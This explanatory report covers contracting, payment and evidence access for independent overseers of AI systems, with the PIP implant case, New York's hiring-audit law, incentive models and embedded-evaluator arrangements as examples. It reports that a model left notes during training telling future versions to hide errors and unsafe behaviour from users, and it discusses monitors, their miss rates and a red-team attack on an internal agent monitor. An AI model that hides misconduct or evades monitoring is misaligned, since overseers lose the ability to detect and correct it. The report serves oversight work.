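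TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

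PIP went bankrupt, so some of the women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the certifier would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification existed to let manufacturers sell their products, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing had aroused suspicion.

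Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what the law required of a certifier. The EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. The law allowed it to do all of these and gave it some discretion over when. But it also had a duty to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations.

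The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of notified bodies' work. Its press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), explains that notified bodies take part to protect the people who use the devices. National law determines when a patient can claim damages from a notified body that fails in its duties.

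A duty that starts only when suspicious evidence appears offers weak protection, because an inspector who sees only what the company has prepared may never find any. An AI buyer should therefore require some checks even when nobody suspects a problem, and choose checks that don't rely on the overseen firm's paperwork. Schmitt's proposed check of invoices might have failed because PIP had falsified them, but a chemical test of the gel would not have depended on the invoices.

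Such a test might not have needed many implants. If half of them contained industrial silicone, a random sample of five would have had a 3 per cent chance of missing it. If a tenth did, the chance would have been 59 per cent with a sample of five and 4 per cent with a sample of 30. The inspector would have had to pick the implants itself and pay a laboratory to test them. Similarly, an auditor who reviews an AI developer's testing procedures can choose a model the developer has already released and repeat some of the tests on it.

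### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that rely heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine the software for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for a closer look, but Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio.

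*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Eleven had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

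These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but decided the law did not apply, because it covers software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its own decisions. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

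The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer might withhold an audit because a poor ratio, though legal under Local Law 144, could help a rejected candidate sue. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

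The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

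The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's technology experts. The 32 companies were also an odd group to check, since all had published audits and employers that had published nothing were more likely to be breaking the law.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

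Accounts differ even on whether the department may look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* argues that the law gives it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt's account of the Comptroller's findings says it has the power but rarely uses it. A contract can prevent this dispute by stating who may start an inspection and whether they need a reason.

### Steps that nobody takes

The cheapest remedy for firms skipping a required step is to make every firm report whether it complied. New York has no central collection of audits, so when an employer publishes no audit, the city can't readily tell whether it broke the law or is exempt. The city could require every employer to file a short statement that either attaches an audit or explains why the law does not apply. This would take each employer perhaps an hour or two. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the statements,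 including those from employers that claimed an exemption.

Inspections need to be unannounced because some firms will lie. Suppose a developer must review its system's error logs daily but skips 20 per cent of days. If it knows when the inspector is coming, it will do the review that day. One unannounced inspection on a random day has a 20 per cent chance of catching a missed review. Five have a 67 per cent chance of catching at least one, and ten have an 89 per cent chance. At $5,000 each, ten inspections would cost $50,000 a year.

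Inspections also disrupt the developer, which has to keep staff available to answer questions and may have to admit outsiders while it is working on something confidential. An inspector can avoid much of this disruption by working remotely, for instance by choosing a past date at random and asking for that day's records within two hours. But a firm that would skip a review might also invent a record of it. Sending the overseer a copy of each log as the system creates it would make records harder to fake, though the overseer would have to store and protect the data.

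### Steps that achieve nothing

TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP took place, but they could not reveal what was in the implants. More inspections would not have helped with PIP's quality system if they had only confirmed that those visits happened.

New York's audits had a milder version of this problem. Auditors could leave out racial or ethnic groups that made up less than 2 per cent of the data, so the published reports lacked 20 per cent of their impact ratios. *Null Compliance* found that most of the missing figures were for indigenous groups. Some employers published the same report as the company that sold them the software, so there were only 13 distinct reports among the 18. None explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

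This is hard to fix by writing more detailed rules. Raji and colleagues cited New York's law as an example of a rule that restricts what an audit covers by specifying what it must contain. But they also warned that companies that commission audits of their environmental and social record often face standards so vague that certification can become a rubber stamp.

Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. The free days in the hospital's sample clause allow this to a limited extent. This freedom lets the overseer follow up on something odd, but it makes two laboratories' results harder to compare, and the developer can't be sure in advance what will count as a pass. An overseer paid by the day could also use it to sell unnecessary tests.

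The buyer can check whether a step is useful by planting faults in the system and seeing how many the laboratory finds. If an attack in Schedule A never reveals any of them, the laboratory could spend that time on something else.

### Steps that have gone stale

A required step can stop being useful even if no one breaks the contract, because attackers may invent a method missing from Schedule A or the developer may replace the version the laboratory tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The laboratory's report to the hospital might apply only to one version of the system and the current form for recording allergies. If either changed, the hospital could no longer rely on the report.

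They would also match the timing of reviews to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for software that changes constantly. The contract also needs a review date. Schedule A could expire every six months unless the laboratory renewed it, so that someone would have to check whether the attacks still made sense.

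Repeating the full test after every system change is expensive. If a 20-day test costs $200,000 and the developer changes its system every month, the sample clause would require 12 tests a year at a cost of $2.4 million, and the laboratory would be testing almost continuously. If only three of the changes were large enough to need a full test and the other nine received a one-day check for $10,000 each, the annual cost would fall to $690,000.

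This saving depends on correctly judging which changes are small. The developer has a reason to call them all small, so the laboratory should decide. Because several small changes can add up to a large one, the clause should also keep its six-month limit.

An expiry date can create a problem if a report lapses before the next test is finished, because doctors may by then depend on the summaries and the hospital would be reluctant to switch the system off. The contract should say what happens in the meantime, for instance by requiring the developer to keep the last version that passed available until the laboratory has tested the new one.

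## Setting the payment

A laboratory can follow every required step and still choose how much effort to put into testing. The hospital's sample clause reserves at least five days for attacks the laboratory chooses. The laboratory could assign those days to its most inventive tester or to a trainee who repeats last year's attacks, and its logs would record five days of work either way. How the hospital pays affects which tester the laboratory assigns.

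### Five ways to pay

Suppose the hospital expects a 20-day test by five people to cost $200,000. It could pay in any of five ways.

| Payment | What it rewards | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee: $200,000 for the finished report | Completing the agreed steps cheaply | Searching beyond those steps |
| Hourly fee: $250 for each hour a tester works | Long hours | Faster methods, and stopping when more testing is pointless |
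| Bounty: $20,000 for each fault found | Finding faults that are easy to count | Examining systems that probably have few faults |
| Fee with clawback: $200,000, repayable if a later check shows that the laboratory missed a fault it should have found | Finding faults that later checks are likely to reveal | Careless clean reports |
| Liability: $200,000, but the laboratory must compensate people harmed by a fault it missed | Finding faults that could lead to large claims | Bids from laboratories that could not survive a claim |

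A laboratory on a fixed fee has no direct reason to hide or invent faults, because it earns the same whatever it reports. But it also earns the same if it barely searches. An hourly fee removes the temptation to stop early and suits work of unpredictable length, such as investigating an accident, but the buyer has to cap the hours.

Under a clawback or liability, a laboratory loses money only for missing faults, so it can protect itself by reporting every oddity as a fault. The hospital should therefore require enough evidence for someone else to reproduce each reported fault. The contract must also define which misses count: the laboratory should repay the fee if one of the agreed attacks would have exposed the fault, but not if finding it took a method invented a year later.

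California's ban on paying IVOs according to their results may still allow a clawback, because the clawback depends on whether the examination was deficient, not on whether the report was favourable. No court has yet considered the question.

Buyers of AI services face a similar choice, usually between a subscription and paying per token, a fragment of text that AI companies use to measure usage. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that paying per token can encourage wordy answers, while a subscription can encourage the provider to cut quality to save money. Hourly and fixed fees have the same respective faults. These faults affect oversight directly when an overseer uses AI for part of its work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, because a laboratory on a fixed fee can use a cheap model and keep the savings.

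The alternative is to pay for measured quality, but a small bonus may achieve nothing. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an AI agent that receives a share of the value of its output and secretly chooses between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one. The agent uses the cheap model unless its share exceeds a certain threshold. In simulations with real models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions, buyers and agents that learned by trial and error settled on contracts close to those predicted.

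A laboratory might face the same kind of threshold. Suppose expert testers cost it $40,000 more than an automated scan and raise the share of planted faults it finds from 50 to 90 per cent. A bonus of $900 per percentage point would bring in only $36,000 more, so the laboratory would keep using the scan. At $1,100 per point, the experts would bring in $44,000 more, enough to cover their extra cost. Sreenivas and Larson's test questions had known answers, but a buyer of oversight rarely has a complete list of a system's faults.

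### How a bounty can drive out good overseers

A bounty looks efficient because the buyer pays only for faults. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, show how it can fail when AI companies adjust their behaviour to the quality of the overseer. They model a regulatory market in which a government adds its own payment to what private overseers earn from AI companies:

1. Each overseer decides whether to invest in good methods. A good overseer often detects unsafe development, and a poor one rarely or never does.
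2. The AI companies see which kind of overseer they have.
3. Each company develops its system safely or cuts corners. Cutting corners is faster and might win the market, but it risks a disaster, and an overseer that catches the company will slow it down.
4. The government pays the overseer. It can't tell directly whether the overseer is good.

The choice of payment matters most when the risk is intermediate, because companies then behave safely only if the overseer is good. If the risk is low enough, they cut corners whatever the overseer does, and if it is high enough, they are careful even without an overseer.

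In the model's main example, a poor overseer makes a profit of 0 before the government's payment and a good one makes −1, because good methods cost 1 more than they bring in. The payment is 1.2 for each company overseen, and the poor overseer detects nothing. The overseers' profits are then:

| Government payment | Good overseer | Poor overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 1.2 to every overseer | 0.2 | 1.2 |
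| Bounty: 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Clawback: 1.2, withdrawn after a missed unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The fixed payment leaves a poor overseer ahead of a good one by the full cost of good methods. The bounty does no better, because companies behave safely when they face a good overseer. The good overseer then catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses 1, while the poor overseer breaks even. Overseers therefore learn not to invest in good methods, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

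A clawback reverses the ranking. The good overseer keeps its payment because its companies are safe, which leaves no problems for it to miss. The poor overseer fails to notice that its companies neglect safety, so the government takes its payment back.

For a good overseer to earn more than a poor one, the payment has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) ÷ (1 − p_l²)

where:

- g is the government's payment per company
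- r_l is a poor (low-quality) overseer's profit before that payment
- r_h is a good (high-quality) overseer's profit before that payment
- p_l is the probability that a poor overseer detects an unsafe company.

The condition comes from comparing the profits of good and poor overseers. A good overseer receives r_h + g, while a poor one receives r_l + g × p_l², because it keeps the payment only if it catches the unsafe companies. The probability p_l is squared, apparently because companies compete in pairs and the overseer has to catch both. In the main example, r_l − r_h is 1 and p_l is 0, so g must exceed 1, and a payment of 1.2 is enough.

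If the poor overseer caught half of unsafe companies, g would have to exceed 1.33, because that overseer would sometimes keep the payment. A buyer with only one system to examine should drop the square, which raises the minimum g to 2.

Bova and colleagues also simulate overseers and companies that gradually copy their more successful peers. With a clawback, good overseers become common but not universal. Once companies behave safely, some overseers adopt weaker methods, and unsafe development returns for a while. Combining the two kinds of payment doesn't help. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), reports that good oversight survived when bounties made up 10 per cent of the payment but collapsed at 20 per cent.

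These results are not evidence against the bug bounties that software companies offer to outsiders who report security holes. The company offers the reward because it wants to repair the holes, it is not normally punished, and skilled researchers earn more than unskilled ones. Bova warns that the problem in the model could arise if regulators began to punish companies directly for what a bug bounty revealed. A rating system that favoured overseers who catch many violations could have the same effect as a bounty. Gujarat's accuracy bonus avoided this problem because an auditor could earn it at a clean plant as well as a dirty one.

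### Misses that nobody discovers

The clawback in the model works because the government always discovers when an overseer has missed an unsafe company, but a real buyer may never find out. The following extension is simple arithmetic added to Bova and colleagues' condition and does not appear in their work.

Let d be the probability that the buyer discovers a miss. A poor overseer now loses its payment only if it misses an unsafe company and the buyer finds out, so the condition becomes

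g × d × (1 − p_l²) > r_l − r_h

With the same numbers as before, g × d must exceed 1. If the buyer discovers a quarter of misses, g must be above 4. At the original payment of 1.2, the buyer would have to discover more than 83 per cent of misses.

| Share of misses the buyer discovers | Payment needed if good work costs $100,000 more |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $100,000 |
| 50% | More than $200,000 |
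| 25% | More than $400,000 |
| 10% | More than $1 million |

The buyer can pay the overseer more or check its work more closely. Raising d from 25 to 50 per cent, for instance by paying for back-checks, would cut the required payment by $200,000 per examination, which would save money if the extra checks cost less than that. A buyer might discover most omitted allergies this way, but it would discover far fewer cases in which an overseer failed to notice that a model could help make a weapon, because nobody may ever use the model to make one.

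Only money that the laboratory might lose counts towards g. If the hospital promises $200,000 but can reclaim only $50,000, g is $50,000. Money the laboratory has already spent is hard to recover, so the hospital could place the reclaimable part with a neutral third party for two years. The laboratory would then need other funds to pay its staff, which a large company can find more easily than a new one.

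The model simplifies oversight in several other ways:

- Companies know how good their overseer is before they decide how safely to behave. A developer that can't tell a thorough laboratory from a careless one may not be deterred by the thorough one.
- Overseers never raise a false alarm or accept a bribe. Bova and colleagues say that companies competing for a large prize might offer overseers more than the government does.
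- The main simulations have 50 AI companies. Bova found that the benefits were weaker with ten, which is closer to the number of leading developers.
- Overseers are willing to take part. Bova and colleagues doubt that many would choose a business in which one missed fault could ruin them.

The clawback also relies on companies responding to good oversight. If they cut corners regardless, a good overseer that catches 60 per cent of them loses about 0.57 under the clawback and 0.28 under the bounty, while a poor one breaks even under either. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this, because overseers stop investing where they can't change behaviour, and the risk there may also be too low to justify slowing companies down. In the model, direct government regulation prevented more unsafe development but also slowed companies whose risks were worth taking. A buyer who believes an AI disaster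 would mainly hurt outsiders has less reason to worry about slowing companies down and more reason to pay above the minimum.

### When pay draws effort away from unmeasured work

A buyer can tie payment too strongly to finding one kind of problem, even if the buyer discovers every problem of that kind that the overseer misses. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In their model, strong incentive pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

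Suppose the hospital's laboratory has 20 days to divide between testing known attacks and searching for unfamiliar problems. A day of testing known attacks exposes one minor fault on average, and five days of searching expose one serious fault. Anyone can confirm a minor fault immediately, but confirming a serious one takes months, so the contract offers $5,000 for each minor fault and nothing extra for a serious one.

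| | Days on the list | Days of open search | Minor faults found | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Fixed fee plus $5,000 per minor fault | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Under the fixed fee, the laboratory has no financial reason to prefer either task, so it divides its time using its professional judgement. Under the bonus, it loses $5,000 in income for every day it spends on open search. If repairing a minor fault saves the hospital $5,000 and repairing a serious one saves $200,000, the fixed fee produces savings of $450,000. The bonus reduces the savings to $100,000, all of which the hospital spends on bonuses.

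Requiring five days of open search would help less than it seems, because the laboratory could assign its weakest tester to those days. The hospital could instead pay a smaller bonus or split the job between two laboratories. One would work through the list and earn a bonus for each fault, while the other did the open search for a fixed fee. This split follows Holmström and Milgrom's advice to group tasks by how easily the employer can measure them. But the hospital would have to pay two teams to learn the system.

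Strong incentives also make the laboratory bear risk. Two equally careful laboratories may find different numbers of faults because one examined a better system. A laboratory that dislikes risk will ask the hospital for a higher average payment to accept it.

Better measurement reduces both problems but costs money, and the buyer may not need to measure everything equally well. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a customer wanted an AI service to use the best of three models but could not see which one had written an answer. The contract first used the answer's length, which was free to check. If the answer was long, the customer paid the service 3 cents without checking its quality. If it was short, the customer paid a stronger model to judge its quality, and paid the service 47 cents if the result was favourable. This contract was worth 14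 per cent more to the customer than the best contract without adaptive checks, which paid by length alone.

A buyer of oversight could apply this method by using the laboratory's logs to choose which reports to examine closely. But the experiment started with known probabilities of each model producing a long or a good answer. Buyers seldom know how a careless laboratory's logs differ from a careful one's, and a laboratory that learned which signal triggered a check could fake that signal.

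### Penalties that a small laboratory cannot pay

If the payment needed for a clawback is too high, the buyer could try a penalty larger than the fee. In the extended condition, a penalty adds to the amount the overseer stands to lose. With d at 25 per cent, a payment of 1.2 and a further penalty above 2.8 would have the same effect as a payment above 4. In Bova's simulations, a large enough penalty also drove out poor overseers unless the risk was very low, but the simulations did not allow for overseers leaving the market or going bankrupt.

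The earlier example of two overseers shows how large the penalty may have to be. Half of all systems are faulty, and the careful overseer misses 10 per cent of faults while the careless one misses 70 per cent. If the buyer discovers a quarter of the misses, the careful overseer pays a penalty after 1.25 per cent of its examinations and the careless one after 8.75 per cent. Careful work therefore cuts the chance of a penalty by 7.5 percentage points. If careful work costs $100,000 more per examination, the penalty has to be at least $1.33 million to make it worthwhile.

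A laboratory with $500,000 in assets would go bankrupt before paying the full penalty. Because it can lose only $500,000, careful work saves it just $37,500 on average, well below the $100,000 that the work costs. Raising the penalty to $10 million wouldn't change this, because the laboratory would still have only $500,000 to lose. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

Large penalties would also deter some careful laboratories. Even the careful overseer has a 22 per cent chance of at least one penalty over 20 examinations. A new laboratory with experts and savings might decide not to bid, while one with no assets would be less deterred. A company as large as Accenture could afford the penalty, but a market open only to such companies would exclude most specialist evaluators.

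The contract should therefore set a penalty that the overseer can pay, and the buyer should check that it has the money. If that amount is too small to encourage careful work, the buyer has to discover more of the problems the overseer misses or rely on other clauses. Professional insurance would help to compensate victims, but the overseer would then lose less from being careless, unless its insurer charged careless overseers more.

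### Making an insurer bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposed a law that would require each developer to insure itself against claims for harm. The overseer would be the insurer, which can bear larger losses. The insurer would examine the developer, set a premium and pay the claims. It could also hire a testing laboratory, which would depend on the insurer for its fee. Unlike a laboratory on a fixed fee, the insurer would lose money if a missed fault led to a claim.

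Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a test and the repairs that follow would reduce that chance to 0.4 per cent. If the developer is uninsured and has assets of only $50 million, the work saves it an average of $300,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it owns. An insurer that covers the full $500 million would save an average of $3 million a year, so it has a reason to require a test that the uninsured developer would consider too expensive.

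Insurance also gives the developer less reason to take care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the developer pay the first part of each loss, charge risky developers more, monitor their behaviour, or refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards. It can also investigate claims and refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's terms. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

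Some of this already happens with less dangerous products. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, smaller AI companies buy insurance to win business customers, and the insurers require safeguards before they offer cover.

Insurers in other industries have a mixed record. Trout cites some that audited their customers and paid for safety research, but also some that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially or even hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because ordinary competition does little to prevent them. The strongest objections to the proposal also concern these accidents.

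**Losses may exceed the insurer's capital.** An insurer with $5 billion that covers a developer against a $500 billion disaster can lose only 1 per cent of the damage. The insurer is then judgment-proof too, although it can pay more than the developer could.

Several proposals would raise more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors place money in a separate legal entity, the developer pays them regular interest, and they lose some or all of the money if a disaster defined in the bond occurs. Because the money is set aside in advance, it is available even if the investors go bankrupt, but the bond covers no more than they put in. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme for disasters that private insurers might not cover. Developers would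 pay a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk.

**Insurers have few past losses from which to set a price.** Years without a disaster give an insurer little evidence about a rare risk, just as they give a government little evidence about its private regulators. Ten developers would have a 37 per cent chance of going a decade without a disaster if each one's annual risk were 1 per cent, and a 74 per cent chance if it were 0.3 per cent, yet the higher risk calls for more than three times the premium. If several insurers compete, the most optimistic one may offer the lowest premium and win the customer.

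Some insurers have responded by trying to avoid the risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the industry saw the technology as too much of a "black box". Transformer argues that insurers can't effectively encourage safer behaviour until they can model the risks of the most advanced systems.

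Trout would require cover only for catastrophic risks and encourage the few largest developers to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Without rivals, the insurer would not need to underprice the risk to win business. It would also benefit from safety research that no single developer wants to fund. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from the improvement than the owner does.

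But a mutual would put the overseen firms in charge of their overseer, much as an industry fund might. Sharing losses would still give its members a reason to be strict with each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal to make developers partly responsible for each other's catastrophic failures, and notes that large American law firms have formed mutuals despite competing for clients. Trout would also forbid a developer to use a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because the risk would stay with the company.

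**Some harms lead to no claim.** An insurer cares about the claims it must pay, which may cover only a small part of the harm. In the earlier example, if successful claims cover only 20 per cent of the damage, preventing that damage saves the insurer $600,000 a year instead of $3 million, and the insurer may no longer require the test.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, conclude that insurance probably won't work without liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a large gap in current American law, under which AI developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that victims can prove would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for new dangers. Trout favours making developers liable without proof of fault, which would give the insurer a reason to look for precautions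 that are not yet standard.

That would not help where nobody can identify the victims or trace the harm to one developer. A patient who suffers an allergic reaction can sue, but thousands of people who each lose a little time or privacy probably won't. In the most extreme catastrophe, there might be no claimants, courts or insurers left. Premiums can't reflect these harms, so oversight of them has to come from required practices or a buyer willing to pay for it directly.

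## Securing the information an overseer needs

A well-paid overseer may look hard but still can't see what the overseen firm keeps hidden. A testing laboratory that receives only a finished model can't find out whether the model's training rewarded lying, even if it would lose its whole fee for a wrong answer. The buyer therefore has to secure the evidence separately, and can work out what to ask for by starting from the claim that the overseer will check. In 2025, OpenAI similarly described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them.

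### From the claim to the evidence

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the copy saved at the end of training, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, says these tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. It says the tests also miss risks from internal use of the model and from the developer's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring.

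The evidence an overseer needs therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Models | Records | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model lacks this capability" | A version without safeguards, with the best available tools | Earlier test results and the model's raw reasoning | Engineers who know how to get its best performance | Enough for many long attempts, and for extra training if users could retrain the model |
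| "The safeguards on the released product work" | The exact version and filters that the public will use | Known ways around the safeguards, and the developer's fixes | The safeguards team | Enough for repeated attacks |
| "Training did not reward deception" | Checkpoints from several stages of training | Training data, transcripts and the reward for each answer | The people who designed the rewards | Enough to question checkpoints and search large sets of transcripts |
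| "Monitoring catches misconduct" | The monitor and the models it watches | Activity that the monitor flagged, a sample of activity that it did not, and a list of what it covers | The people who review alerts | Enough to stage misconduct and run the monitor on it |
| "Our own tests would reveal a deceptive model" | Released and unreleased models | The developer's tests, results and transcripts | The people who designed the tests | Enough to run the overseer's own tests for comparison |
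| "The company follows its own safety policy" | Usually none | Dated policies, release decisions, exceptions and internal messages | Managers who made the decisions, and staff who objected | Little |

A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, so an overseer assessing capability needs a version that doesn't refuse. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the software around it.

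To check claims about safeguards, an overseer needs access to the version that users will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own external testing had confirmed the safeguards blocked every verified serious method of getting help with cyberattacks.

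Training records can contain evidence that never appears in the finished model's behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* recounts OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An overseer could find such notes in the training transcripts but might miss them by only questioning the released model.

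An overseer can test a monitoring system by trying to defeat it. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The two employees found several new vulnerabilities.

The overseer also needs records of tasks the monitor did not flag. Suppose AI agents complete 1 million tasks inside a company. The monitor flags 500, and reviewers confirm misconduct in 400 of them. From those records alone, the overseer can calculate that a fifth of the alerts were false, but not how much misconduct the monitor missed. To estimate that, it reads 2,000 unflagged tasks, drawn at random, and finds misconduct in two. This suggests about 1,000 missed cases, which would mean that the monitor caught only about 29 per cent of the misconduct. Two cases are too few for a precise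 figure, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 77 per cent.

Interviews have a similar problem if the firm chooses which employees are interviewed. Suppose 200 people worked on a release, and ten of them know that a manager overrode a safety warning. If the overseer interviews 20 at random, it has a 66 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If the firm chooses the 20, it can leave them all out.

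METR (2025) reviewed an early Anthropic risk report using pre-existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The pre-existing documents deserve particular weight because their writers could not shape them to suit an overseer's questions. A contract that offers only briefings and written answers excludes these documents.

### What each assurance level supports

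An overseer with little access can still reach a sound conclusion if it claims no more than its evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the overseer relies on | What it can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if that information is right | The best of existing practice |
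| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and fewer company statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | That the company has not deceived the overseer in any way that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

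A developer could send the laboratory a more cautious version of a model than the one it runs for customers. At AAL-1, the laboratory might not notice, and its report would be accurate only for the version it received. With the wider access of AAL-2, it could compare that version with the developer's release records. It would need AAL-4 to rule out the possibility that the developer had falsified those records too, as PIP falsified its invoices.

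Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general. A buyer who reads that an audit "verified" a company's safety should ask at which assurance level, because no overseer can yet promise to detect a determined fraud.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Clubic, a French technology news site, reports that they have desks, company equipment and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

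Anthropic divides outside evaluators into three tiers:

- **Lowest:** the evaluator investigates a specific question with whatever access Anthropic grants, and publishes only with Anthropic's agreement.
- **Middle:** the evaluator sees more and publishes freely, except for information that Anthropic may redact.
- **Highest:** the evaluator has the same right to publish and nearly the access of an employee.

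METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Newer partners start lower while Anthropic finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and may receive broader rights afterwards.

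The same system applies to Accenture. As of mid-October, METR was the only organization in the highest tier, so Accenture did not yet have the employee-like access that Anthropic had described in September. Accenture and Faculty, an AI company it bought in 2026, are to attack Anthropic's models, evaluate their alignment and test their safeguards.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI gave four organisations narrower assignments instead of giving one team broad access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these assignments from the evaluators' side. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for all four assignments.

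| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of internal risk evaluators, including conversations with staff | No customer data or privileged legal messages; model architecture only with internal approval | No veto; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
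| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic chooses to grant | Confined to that review | Only with Anthropic's agreement |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | Attacks, alignment and safeguards | Below the highest tier in October | Depend on its tier | With Anthropic's agreement in the lowest tier; subject to redactions in the middle one |
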